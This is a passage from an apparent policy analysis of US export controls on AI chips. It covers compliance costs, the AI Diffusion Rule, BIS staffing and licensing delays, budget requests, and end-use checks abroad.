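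## What does compliance cost when the rules cover ordinary products sold in large volumes?

A cloud provider can easily afford to find out who owns a customer that spends a million dollars a month, but the check takes about as long when the customer wants a single graphics card. If it takes five hours of a compliance officer's time, at the $38 an hour that BIS uses in one of its estimates, it costs $190. That is less than a thousandth of a percent of the price of a $50 million chipmaking machine, but it is 12 percent of the price of a $1,600 graphics card and probably more than the shop earns on the sale.

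The machine's maker also has less to find out about its customers, because it sells to a few factories and its own engineers install and service the machines there. Retailers sell thousands of graphics cards to buyers they never deal with again.

### How a gaming card became a controlled export

Most gaming hardware falls outside the chip controls because its TPP is below 4,800. When BIS revised its tests in October 2023, one gaming card, the RTX 4090, was above that threshold. PC Gamer's *No more Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs for China* reported that this was the first time a gaming card had made the export list. The card can perform about 660 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 5,280 (660 × 8). Three RTX 4090s match an H100's TPP, although their memory is much slower and they lack the H100's fast links to other chips.

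At this speed, how Nvidia markets the card determines only whether an exporter can use a license exception, although TechSpot suggested soon afterward that the card might have escaped the ban because Nvidia does not market it for data centers.

A gaming PC that contains the card falls under the controls too. A commenter on the 2022 rule asked for an exemption for computers with a single controlled chip, but BIS (2023) refused. A PC builder that ships abroad therefore has to know the TPP of the cards it installs.

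Nvidia soon offered a slightly slower card for China, the RTX 4090D. Its TPP is under 4,800, so Nvidia could sell it there, as PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* explained.

For the RTX 4090, BIS created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing, or NAC. It covers exports to China and the other D:5 countries, and to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. It is open to every controlled chip except the more powerful ones designed or marketed for data centers. At least 25 days before shipping, the exporter files a notice through BIS's online licensing system. BIS asks for the chip's TPP, its performance density and a data sheet showing how the maker markets it. The notice also names the parties and gives the shipment's volume and value, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). BIS then has 25 days to tell the exporter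 whether it needs a license. JD Supra warned exporters not to expect routine approval, because BIS reviews each notice for national security concerns.

The exception shortens the wait more than it reduces the paperwork. An exporter still fills in much of the ordinary license application form, but waits 25 days instead of the 62 that BIS took on average to process a license application in 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. Because the exporter names the parties in the notice, the exception suits a company that orders 200 workstations better than a distributor that wants to stock shops and doesn't know who the customers will be. In a 2025 paperwork filing, *License Exceptions and Other Authorizations*, BIS estimated that it would receive only 76 notices a year, including those under a separate exception for certain chip factories.

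In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS added questions about whether the buyer would combine the chips into a cluster, how powerful the cluster would be and who would use it. Reviewers would also check whether a chip had a TPP above 2,800 or a memory bandwidth above 1,000 gigabytes per second. The RTX 4090 exceeds the first limit and barely exceeds the second. The questions are not known to have survived the rule's rescission.

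### What would it take to license AI chips worldwide?

The AI Diffusion Rule was the broadest attempt so far to license AI chips worldwide. BIS required a license to send the stronger chips to any country, but removed much of that requirement through exceptions. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, were largely exempt. A company based in one of them could buy chips without a license after signing a one-time promise not to pass the chips on to outsiders or let outsiders use them to train the largest models. The old restrictions stayed in place for the D:5 countries and Macau. The rule also restricted exports of the most powerful unpublished AI models.

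Everyone else, from India to Poland, was in a middle group and had three main ways to buy:

- A buyer could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, provided it did not buy through a distributor. It had to certify that it was still under the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS the certificate.
- A seller could apply for a license, which BIS would normally grant until the country had used up its quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. BIS could double the quota if the country's government promised to protect the chips.
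- A data center operator could become a validated end-user, with a much larger allowance of its own.

"Universal" validation was for operators from the United States and the 18 allies. It let them build in most countries, but they could place no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. "National" validation gave an operator a separate allowance in each country, which grew every quarter until 2027.

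Dividing by 15,800 turns these limits into numbers of H100s:

| Limit in the rule | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment under the small-order exception that the exporter had to report separately | 3.2 million | 200 |
| Small-order exception, per buyer and year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Total at which an allied buyer's signed promise had to go to BIS | 253 million | 16,000 |
| National validated operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
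| Quota for a whole country through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National validated operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Chips in factories and warehouses did not count toward the quotas if their owners could account for them. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the regulatory text, which required companies to track how many chips entered and left each facility and update the count at least every six months. This manufacturing exception is the one that remained after the rule ended.

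BIS expected the new requirements to produce 800 more submissions. If all 800 were license applications, which BIS estimated at 29.6 minutes each, the added paperwork would take about 395 hours. If they were all reports under license exceptions, at 1.5 hours each, it would take 1,200 hours. At $38 an hour, the added paperwork would cost between $15,000 and $46,000 worldwide.

The figure of 800 submissions is very hard to believe. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the cloud provider Oracle, counted about 143 countries in the middle group, so 800 submissions would average fewer than six per country. Yet the rule required a certificate from every buyer that used the small-order exception, however few chips it bought, and a license for every purchase through a distributor.

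### Objections from the companies

Nvidia complained in a statement that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware." This was true only in the narrow sense that BIS brought the fastest gaming cards under the worldwide license requirement. BIS also extended Advanced Computing Authorized, a related exception to NAC that requires no advance notice, to every country outside D:5 and Macau. A shop in Warsaw could have kept buying RTX 4090s much as before, though its supplier would have had to classify the card correctly and confirm that the exception applied.

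Oracle (2025) described data center chips as common components of cloud services for banks, hospitals and customer support. In *America Last*, Glueck (2025) argued that chips in these services pose no threat, because the cloud provider owns them, knows where they are and has tied them to a particular system. He is right that the provider knows where they are, but it can reassign a chip from fraud detection to training a language model without moving it, so a chip's past use does not show how it will be used next.

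Glueck also calculated that the 25 and 7 percent limits would let a provider serve only about three and a half of the 143 countries, since 25 divided by 7 is 3.57. That holds only if the provider puts the full 7 percent in each country it enters. A provider that put 1 percent in each could serve 25. His better point is that the limits depended on how many chips a provider had in total, including those it used for gaming in the United States. A provider could therefore be allowed to send more chips to India because it had installed more in Texas, even though this did not make India a safer destination for chips.

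Oracle's complaints about validated status concern compliance costs more directly. Oracle (2024) had predicted "huge, new reporting and regulatory burdens" from an early version of the plan. The final rule required universal validated operators to meet FedRAMP High, a security standard for the US government's own data, and to pay for outside audits. According to Glueck, no foreign data center met that standard, because it requires a location under US jurisdiction. If BIS had applied that requirement literally, the main route for large American providers would have been useless abroad.

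The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, sent BIS eleven pages of objections. It expected the quotas to make sellers apply early and for more chips than they needed, partly to block competitors. One large cloud company could use up a country's entire quota. India and Luxembourg had the same quota, and a replacement for a broken chip could count against it. The association also noted that BIS had introduced a second definition of "ultimate consignee" that conflicted with the existing one in the EAR, and still had not defined "headquartered". These definitions matter because a company that sells thousands of units has to turn each one into a step that its order staff can follow.

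One of the association's objections seems weaker. It calculated that chips with a combined TPP of 0.9 million could use up 2.7 million of quota, because they would count against the quota of each country where a factory worked on them. The manufacturing exception would have prevented most of this, though it did not cover repairs or government-controlled factories.

The association also objected that the small-order exception excluded sales through distributors. It argued that a server maker typically knows the final user even when a distributor handles the sale, because the maker has to understand the customer's network and power supply to deliver the right product. If so, a duty to identify that user costs manufacturers less than the industry implies when it complains about monitoring in general. The same reasoning doesn't apply to graphics cards, which anyone can install.

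### What did the rule's defenders say?

The government replied that most buyers would never need a license. An official fact sheet, which The FPS Review reprinted, stated that the "overwhelming majority" of orders, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations, were for fewer than about 1,700 advanced chips. This may well be true, and it does not contradict the companies. Most orders can be small while most chips go to a few huge buyers, and Nvidia's and Oracle's revenue depends on the number of chips rather than the number of orders. But the exclusion of distributors weakens the fact sheet's argument, because a university that wants 32 chips will often buy them from a reseller, and under the rule that purchase needed a license.

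Others defended the quotas as a substitute for checks. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the strict caps an admission that the government cannot police every point in the supply chain. If fewer surplus chips circulate in the middle countries, fewer can leak to China, however well or badly each seller checks its customers. This is a sensible response to high volume, but somebody still has to count the chips, and honest buyers who arrive after a quota is full lose out.

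CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, by a former TSMC lawyer and a trade specialist, expressed more doubt about counting purchases under the small-order exception, which relied on buyers to report how much they had already bought. A buyer that had reached its limit could ask another company to order for it, and the exporter would probably never find out.

In April 2025 seven Republican senators urged the Commerce Department to withdraw the rule, citing "burdensome constraints on US companies", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The next month BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS announced this on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most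 of the requirements.

The department has not changed its position since. 3DTested quotes a 2026 statement that the rule was "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous." The department also withdrew a draft of new worldwide rules that year, and Shilov, a technology journalist, thought disagreement inside the government was the likely reason. The department's May 2025 decision came after companies had prepared for the rule but before they had to operate under its main requirements, so its critics and defenders were both relying on forecasts of what worldwide licensing would cost.

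### The official price of a form

Federal agencies must estimate how long their paperwork takes. The table lists BIS's estimates for the chip rules. BIS applies its $38 hourly rate only to license exceptions, but the table uses it throughout so that the entries are comparable.

| Paperwork | BIS's estimate | Cost at $38 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| License application | 29.6 minutes | $18.75 |
| Certification for chip sales to China, under the January 2026 rule | 17 minutes | $10.77 |
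| Report under a license exception, on average | 1.5 hours | $57.00 |
| NAC notice | 1 hour | $38.00 |
| Electronic export filing | 3 minutes | $1.90 |
| Keeping a record | Less than 1 minute | Less than $0.64 |

In its 2025 filing, BIS estimated that all license exceptions, most of them unrelated to chips, require 31,785 responses and 43,081 hours a year, or $1.64 million. A broader notice covers licensing, shipping and enforcement reports. According to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Annoying Licensing Forms*, the notice's estimate is about 2.2 million respondents and 97,456 hours, an average of 2.6 minutes each.

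Some of these numbers look like placeholders. BIS allows one hour each for 76 notices under NAC and its companion exception, 200 sets of special records, and 5,000 miscellaneous reports. It evidently gave more thought to the 20 hours it allows for a half-yearly report on encryption products and the 25 hours for a one-time report on foreign technology. It's hard to see why a notice that requires a chip's technical data and the names of everyone in the deal should take a twentieth as long as an encryption report.

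BIS also listed no costs for equipment or software, because exporters need no special tools to fill in the forms. It invited comments on these estimates in September 2025 and received none, even from companies that had called the Diffusion Rule a threat to American leadership, perhaps because the forms are a small part of what they spend.

### A distributor with 2,000 sales

A hypothetical distributor makes 2,000 controlled sales abroad each year. Only 200 of them need a license application, and another 100 need a report or notice under an exception, but every sale needs an export filing and a record.

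| Task | Number | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export filings | 2,000 | 3 minutes | 100 |
| Records | 2,000 | 1 minute | 33 |
| License applications | 200 | 29.6 minutes | 99 |
| Exception reports | 100 | 1.5 hours | 150 |
| Total | | | 382 |

At $38 an hour this costs about $14,500 a year, or $7.26 per sale. One employee could do it in ten weeks.

These hours cover the forms but leave out nearly everything a seller must do before it can complete them honestly. Suppose the distributor spends half an hour on each sale screening the names and reading the order, which takes 1,000 hours. If one sale in twenty raises a red flag and each of those 100 inquiries takes eight hours, that adds 800 hours. The 1,800 hours cost $68,400. Screening software adds $30,000, and 100 hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour adds $50,000. With the forms, the total is about $163,000, or $81 per sale,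 which is 11 times the official figure. All of these additions are guesses, and a careful distributor could easily spend twice as much.

The cost of compliance depends mostly on how many sales raise red flags. Read literally, BIS's warning signs about customers who are new to AI chips or are buying more of them cover almost every large sale. Investigating all 2,000 sales for eight hours each would take the distributor 16,000 hours, the work of about eight full-time employees, and cost $608,000.

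Most of that work would go into false alarms. Suppose 4 of the 2,000 sales are attempts at diversion, and the distributor's checks flag 3 of them along with 5 percent of the honest sales. The distributor would investigate about 103 sales to find 3 bad ones. The honest buyers in the other 100 would have to explain themselves and wait, and some would go elsewhere. A company that sells ten machines a year with equally inaccurate checks would investigate an honest buyer about once every two years.

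Waiting for a license can cost a distributor more than filling out all the forms. A distributor that borrowed $10 million at 8 percent to buy servers pays about $136,000 in interest during a 62-day wait, while BIS puts the cost of the application at $18.75. But the wait causes that loss only if the servers sit in a warehouse. When chips are scarce, the distributor can sell them to another customer and fill the licensed order later.

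Nobody seems to have measured these costs well. BIS's figures are forecasts of time spent on paperwork, and the industry's objections to the Diffusion Rule contain no competing estimate. The Semiconductor Industry Association does not say how many hours its members spend on checks, and Glueck does not estimate the cost of an audit. Lost sales are even harder to measure, since a customer that buys from Huawei rarely says whether paperwork was the reason. The official estimates certainly understate the cost of compliance, but the evidence does not show whether the true figure is five times higher or fifty times higher.

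### Do the rules weigh more on small companies?

Some compliance costs hardly depend on sales. Whether a company sells ten servers or ten thousand, it needs someone who understands the EAR, a screening service and access to a lawyer. Suppose this minimum costs $150,000 a year. That is 0.0015 percent of revenue for a chip designer with $10 billion in sales, but 1.5 percent for a reseller with $10 million. If the reseller would otherwise keep 5 percent of its revenue as profit, compliance takes 30 percent of that profit.

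Large designers have duties that resellers don't, such as dealing with foundries and applying for approved status, but they can spread the cost over millions of chips. Tom's Hardware argued that the January 2026 rule on sales to China would hurt smaller chipmakers because every shipment has to go through an independent American laboratory. A small maker's export allowance is based on its American sales, which are low, so it would spread the cost of testing over fewer chips.

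Even a large company can lack the means to comply with export controls. In 2020, the US export control team at Bosch, the German engineering company, was small and "did not have sufficient expertise or resources" to deal with a new rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's account of BIS's case against the company. Bosch's German subsidiaries went on to sell sensors and software to Huawei without the licenses they needed.

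BIS makes little allowance for small firms. In its paperwork filing, it states that exporters must submit the same information regardless of size. It also prepared no analysis of the Diffusion Rule's effect on small businesses, because the law exempts rules of this kind. It does run seminars and answer questions, which helps resellers that know they need to ask. In fiscal year 2025, it responded to 35,516 calls and emails from exporters.

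The burden on small resellers also affects enforcement, since a reseller is often the only company that has spoken to the final buyer. If honest resellers close because they can't afford the checks, more of the trade may go to those that skip them. The Semiconductor Industry Association similarly argued that universal validated status would concentrate the cloud market among a few large providers. A concentrated market would be easier to supervise, but customers would face higher prices and have less choice.

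### What do thresholds let through?

A performance threshold is the cheapest way to limit the burden. The designer calculates the TPP once for each product, and every shop can then sell those below the threshold without asking about the buyer. The drawback is that anyone can buy products just below the threshold in any quantity. About 16,500 cards with a TPP just below 4,800 have the combined processing performance of 5,000 H100s. Their slow connections would make them poorly suited to training a large AI model, but they could run smaller models well.

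A volume threshold exempts small sales of powerful chips instead. Suppose that 1,900 of the distributor's 2,000 sales are single servers with 8 H100s and the other 100 are orders for 400 H100s each. If the distributor had to investigate only orders above 100 chips, it would skip 95 percent of the inquiries and still cover 40,000 of the 55,200 chips, or 72 percent. But the remaining 15,200 chips have a combined TPP of 240 million, 20 times the level at which BIS now restricts data centers that serve Chinese companies. Smugglers would also soon learn to split their purchases into orders small enough to be exempt.

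The Diffusion Rule's yearly limit per buyer would have stopped one company from splitting its orders like this, but somebody with ten companies could still have bought 17,000 H100s a year without a license, as long as all ten signed their certificates.

Thresholds also go out of date. The Semiconductor Industry Association said the small-order limit was outdated from the start, because the TPP of some members' products had nearly quadrupled in two years. A limit of 26.9 million TPP allows 1,700 H100s but only about 750 of Nvidia's later B200s. By this measure, the two orders can do the same work, so the lower chip count does not prove the limit was too low. The better argument for raising it is that developers keep building larger clusters, so a fixed amount of computing power falls further behind what the leading models use each year. An old limit therefore catches more and more ordinary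 purchases that have little to do with the models BIS worries about.

Every exemption adds its own conditions. BIS conceded in 2023 that focused controls can be more complex than a ban on a whole country. The small-order exception, for example, comes with certificates, yearly totals and a special definition of a consignee. BIS could simplify the rules by counting chips per building rather than per order or per buyer, since a large data center is much harder to fake than a shell company. Single servers and gaming cards would stay exempt, because no seller can afford to track them.

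## Does the US regulator have enough staff?

BIS reviews applications to export firearms, aircraft parts and fracking equipment as well as AI chips. It also investigates whether imports threaten national security, which can lead to tariffs. In fiscal year 2024 it had 585 funded positions for all of this work. In *Export Controls* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced how the bureau reached that size. The table uses GAO's figures, and the last row is calculated from them by subtraction.

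| Part of BIS | Funded positions, 2013 | Funded positions, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration (writes rules, reviews license applications) | 217 | 218 |
| Export Enforcement (investigates violations) | 171 | 247 |
| Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services | 0 | 104 |
| Leadership and support | 15 | 16 |
| Total | 403 | 585 |

BIS gave 104 of the 182 added positions to the third office in the table, which it set up in 2022. That office looks for foreign threats in the technology Americans buy and does not deal with exports. It now works mainly on a rule to keep Chinese and Russian software and parts out of internet-connected cars. The bureau's funding doubled over the same years, a rise of 52 percent after inflation.

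BIS's Export Administration gained one position in eleven years. In that time, BIS created the AI chip controls, restricted far more trade with Russia and took over the State Department's licensing of certain firearms.

### How heavy is the licensing load?

BIS processed 24,782 license applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023. Dividing by the positions in Export Administration gives a rough workload (GAO's staffing figure of 218 is for 2024, a year later than the applications):

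24,782 ÷ 217 ≈ 114 applications per position

37,943 ÷ 218 ≈ 174 applications per position

At 2,000 working hours a year, that leaves 17.5 hours for each application in 2013 and 11.5 hours in 2023.

This ratio understates the load on a licensing officer, because many people in Export Administration write regulations or meet foreign officials and never review an application. It also counts vacant positions. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the bureau's 585 positions were vacant, spread evenly across its main offices. If 9 percent of the licensing unit's positions were vacant, the load was about 191 applications per person.

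Some of BIS's other work decreased. Companies asked BIS to classify 3,700 products in 2023, down from 5,577 in 2013, and BIS reviewed about 1,000 fewer questions about which agency controls an item. The ratio also leaves out staff at the Defense, Energy and State Departments, who review many of the applications.

The ratio also gives every application the same weight. A rifle scope for a dealer in Canada and 4,000 AI chips for a six-month-old reseller in Johor each count as one application. Suppose BIS receives 29,000 routine applications a year that take 5 hours each and 1,500 difficult ones that take 40. Reviewing them would take 205,000 hours, which would require 128 reviewers if each has 1,600 hours a year after leave and training. If the number of difficult applications doubled, the total number of applications would rise by 5 percent, but BIS would need 38 more reviewers.

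GAO wanted BIS to do this kind of calculation with real numbers. The bureau had last assessed its whole workload in 2016, in a study meant to guide its budgets from 2018 through 2022, but its budget requests did not mention the study after fiscal 2017. Officials could not explain why, because the employees who had worked on it had left. Officials also told GAO that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead. In March 2024, BIS called for more enforcement and technical experts in a document that referred to a staffing model, but it did not give GAO the model.

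The Commerce Department agreed in 2025 to develop a long-term plan. Until it publishes the plan, nobody can say with much confidence how many people BIS needs. There is better evidence that the licensing unit's work grew by about half while its size stayed the same.

### Did licensing stall in 2025?

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, in an average of 62 days. It points out that this is well within the statutory benchmark of 90 days and close to the 2024 average of 60, even though the government shut down for 43 days in the last quarter.

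The press account of staff losses comes mainly from Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (10 April 2026), available in full as TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Bloomberg interviewed more than 20 people, all anonymous, and compared staff lists with LinkedIn profiles. It found that nearly a fifth of the 218 people in Export Administration had left. At least 15 licensing officers were gone, as was the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior jobs had changed hands since the start of 2025.

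For the bureau as a whole, they cited government personnel data showing a drop of 101 employees, or 19 percent, since 2024. That implies a fall from about 530 people to about 430. The starting figure is close to GAO's count of 533, which is 585 positions less 52 vacancies.

The bureau's 19 percent is a net fall in head count, while the licensing unit's "nearly a fifth" counts people who left, some of whom BIS may have replaced. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff, but that figure covers the whole department, of which BIS is a small part.

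Some of the evidence comes from named sources rather than anonymous ones. In January, the trade lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026) had already written in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that longtime officials had left and that waits for commercially sensitive licenses had risen sharply.

### How both accounts could be true

Warren compares the 62 days with an average of 38 in 2023, while BIS compares them with 60 in 2024. If all three figures are right, most of the increase came before the present administration took office. But the 60-day figure is hard to check, because Warren was still asking for BIS's 2024 annual report in July 2026.

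An average can also hide long waits. If three applications take 40 days each and a fourth takes 128, the average is 62 days, but the fourth applicant would have a fair complaint about the delay.

BIS's average also covers only applications it has decided, so one that has been waiting for 200 days does not affect the figure yet. Bloomberg's sources said that the number of processed licenses fell by about 25 percent in 2025, while a person familiar with the bureau's operations said that applications fell by 15 percent. If BIS had received 100 applications in 2024 and processed all of them, it would have received 85 in 2025 and processed 75. That would leave 10 undecided, or about seven weeks of work at the 2025 pace.

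Warren asked BIS how many applications it had received and how many it had processed. Comparing the two numbers would show whether a backlog has built up, but the annual report gives only the number processed.

The Semiconductor Industry Association looked only at its members' exports of chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain, and found an average license wait of 76 days in the first half of 2025. The person familiar with BIS replied that such exports need a license only if the chips could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. If so, these cases were unusually sensitive, which makes longer waits less surprising.

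### Was the shortage of staff to blame?

The same person blamed the fall in output partly on the shutdown and partly on the lower number of applications. Together, these are consistent with the 25 percent fall that Bloomberg reported. The 43-day shutdown removed 12 percent of the year, and applications were at 85 percent of their earlier level. 88 percent of 85 percent is about 75 percent.

But the shutdown began in the fourth quarter, so it can't explain why chip companies were waiting 76 days in the first half of the year. An earlier pause probably explains part of that wait. BIS stopped processing new applications in February 2025 during a policy review, then lifted and reinstated the pause several times, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025).

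Departures alone do not explain the delays. Even if a fifth of the licensing unit had left on January 1, 2025 and BIS had replaced nobody, the remaining staff of roughly 175 would have processed about 174 applications each. That is the same load as in 2023, when the average wait was 38 days. But experience also matters. Nine of the senior officials who left had worked at BIS for ten years or more, and a replacement will need longer to judge a complicated chip sale.

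Draft legislation that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June puts the 2024 total at more than 45,000 applications, worth over $500 billion. (Bloomberg's figure of a 25 percent fall in 2025 implies a 2024 total near 41,000. One source may be using fiscal years and the other calendar years.) A surge of that size could explain why waits grew in 2024 while the unit was still almost fully staffed. But the average wait did not come down in 2025, when volume fell by a quarter to a third.

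Bloomberg's sources said one reason for the delays was that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final word. Earlier heads of the bureau rarely got involved in individual applications. BIS handles more than a hundred licenses a day, so Kessler would need at least five hours to spend three minutes on each. He has software to speed this up and presumably looks closely at only a few. Still, if applications are waiting for one person at the top, hiring more reviewers will not shorten the wait.

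The person familiar with BIS said that the account of Lutnick's involvement was false and that tighter control had not caused a backlog. But in November, some former officials also described "micromanaging" under Lutnick in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026).

BIS reportedly rushed the H200 approvals for China, so some AI chip applications moved faster than others. Bloomberg's sources said that when companies complained about delays, Kessler told them to call him, an option more useful to Nvidia than to a reseller that files one application a year.

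BIS's licensing workload will probably grow again, because the November 2026 rule extended the license requirement to five more countries. Even 2,000 more applications a year would take BIS another 24 days to process at its 2025 pace.

### What did BIS ask for in 2027?

The administration proposed the largest budget increase in the bureau's history for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. In July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

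| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Kessler thought the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Taken literally, even one order of magnitude would mean about 3,000 people, but the request would slightly more than double the unit. His testimony includes no workload calculation to support the 669 positions, so GAO's complaint about earlier requests seems to apply to this one too.

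The trade lawyer Torres (2026) reads 1,077 as the total number of positions BIS wants to fund. This must be right, because Kessler listed 370 new enforcement positions and 38 for engineers and technical experts, and he asked for no increase at the office that handles connected cars. Some summaries make the request sound much bigger. For example, Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* describes it as the "addition of 1,077" full-time positions.

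Those additions are also consistent with a total of 1,077. BIS had 585 positions in 2024 and has since added 52 in enforcement, which makes 637. Kessler's 408 would bring that to 1,045. The remaining 32 could be for tariff investigations, for which he wanted another $20 million.

Of the 370 enforcement positions requested, 290 are for agents and 57 are for people to generate leads and prosecute cases, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The other 23 are presumably for support. Lutnick told House appropriators in April that the agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

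Enforcement would receive $179 million of the $215 million increase, or 83 percent, leaving much less to help companies waiting for licenses. Even the 38 technical experts, who would work in Export Administration, would mainly support investigations. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's note *More Guards, No Guides* criticizes this imbalance in its title. The criticism is fair because slow licensing also weakens enforcement. If honest buyers have to wait for months, some will be tempted by a supplier who offers the same servers without the paperwork.

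### What has Congress provided?

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a full budget for fiscal 2027. The last full-year amount is the $235 million for fiscal 2026, given in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*. It was $44 million more than the year before.

The administration requested $303 million for BIS for 2026. The House committee's bill provided all of it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025), but the Senate committee approved only $211 million, according to the same publication's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). BIS ended up with 39 percent of the increase it had sought.

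The two chambers are much closer this year. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* shows the full $450 million, and the committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May. A November draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) has $414,189,000, which would cover 83 percent of the increase. Neither version has become law, but if either does, BIS will probably get most of what it wants.

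The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Stopgaps normally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending. At that rate, BIS has about $46 million for the 72 days from 1 October, about half of what the request would have given it. It can hardly recruit hundreds of agents with that, and Congress may pass another stopgap.

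### What can't more money fix quickly?

Export Enforcement added 76 positions between 2013 and 2024, or about seven a year. BIS now wants to add 370 in one year. A new agent has to pass a background check, train as a criminal investigator and then learn the EAR. If BIS selects someone in February 2027, vetting takes six months and training takes four, that agent would start casework in December 2027, after the fiscal year that paid for the hiring has ended.

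The timing of funding makes this harder. Congress finished the 2026 budget in late January, almost four months into the fiscal year. If the 2027 budget is as late, BIS will have about eight months to commit most of its 2027 funds before they expire. The Senate draft would help by letting BIS keep $94 million until it is spent.

Experienced agents would also have to train the recruits, who would outnumber the unit's current staff. If each recruit takes up a tenth of a colleague's time in the first year, the bureau would lose the work of 37 people that year. Posting 40 more officials abroad would also take time, because each needs a place at an embassy and the host country's consent.

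Hiring more agents will not help much if BIS lacks engineers. Before prosecutors can charge anyone with smuggling servers, someone has to establish that the servers needed a license by working out the total processing performance (TPP) and classification of the chips inside them. That person may have to defend the answer as a witness in a criminal trial. In 2023, BIS made 3,411 determinations on whether a transaction needed a license, 54 percent more than in 2013.

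Under the 2027 request, BIS would hire about ten enforcement staff for every technical expert. The 38 experts would roughly match the number of people who have left the licensing unit, so Export Administration might only get back to its 2024 size. BIS also has to compete for a small group of chip engineers with the companies it regulates, such as Nvidia and AMD, where engineers can earn far more than in government.

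### Why don't the licensing systems share files?

BIS also slows itself down with its computer systems. GAO found that an application and the documents needed to judge it are spread over several of them:

- BIS processes the application in an unclassified system of its own, which reviewers at other agencies normally can't open.
- It sends the application to the Defense, Energy and State Departments through a classified system that belongs to the Defense Department.
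- It keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign companies on a separate classified website, and other agencies have to request access.
- If the agencies disagree about an application, it sends them further information by classified email.

In the case of the order for 500 servers in Johor, BIS might have a report that raises doubts about the reseller, but a reviewer at the Energy Department would not find it attached to the application. Energy officials told GAO that they don't always know that such a report exists, so they may not think to search for it. Only a limited number of people at the Defense and Energy Departments can open the website.

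Reviewers sometimes get around this problem by recommending denial of an application, because a formal disagreement obliges everyone to share what they know. This wastes time, since an application that an officer might have settled in an afternoon then goes to a committee. Adding reviewers would not fix this and might produce more such disputes.

Poor communication also affects license conditions, which matter a great deal for AI chips. Defense officials identified seven licenses from which they said BIS had removed conditions after an interagency committee had agreed to them. BIS told GAO that it had imposed the conditions on two of the licenses, and that those it removed from the other five were redundant or did not apply to the transaction. Even if BIS is right, the Defense Department learned of the changes only when it looked up the old licenses while reviewing new applications. If BIS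 can drop a condition without telling the agency that asked for it, that agency cannot rely on the condition when it agrees to a sale.

BIS acknowledged that no single system holds everything the reviewers need. It said it could adapt its own system to pass documents to the Defense Department's, and it sought $3.5 million in its 2025 budget request to begin a wider modernization. Representative Jason Crow introduced a modernization bill, *H.R. 4920* (2025), and a related amendment from June 2026 would authorize $25 million a year through 2029. Neither is known to have become law. That annual sum is less than an eighth of the increase BIS requested for 2027, and shared files would help every reviewer at four agencies, including those already trained.

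## How much can inspections abroad verify?

License files and shipping records show where a company said its chips would go, but BIS has to send someone to find out whether they are there. In an end-use check, a US official visits a foreign company that has ordered or received controlled goods. A pre-license check, done before BIS decides on a license, should establish whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible use for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, the official looks for the goods after delivery.

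BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Of these, 1,786 took place after shipment and only 54 before a licensing decision, or about one pre-license check for every 565 license applications that BIS processed in calendar year 2025. A pre-license visit should catch problems like New Matrix's vacant office in Beijing.

### From a shipping record to a rating

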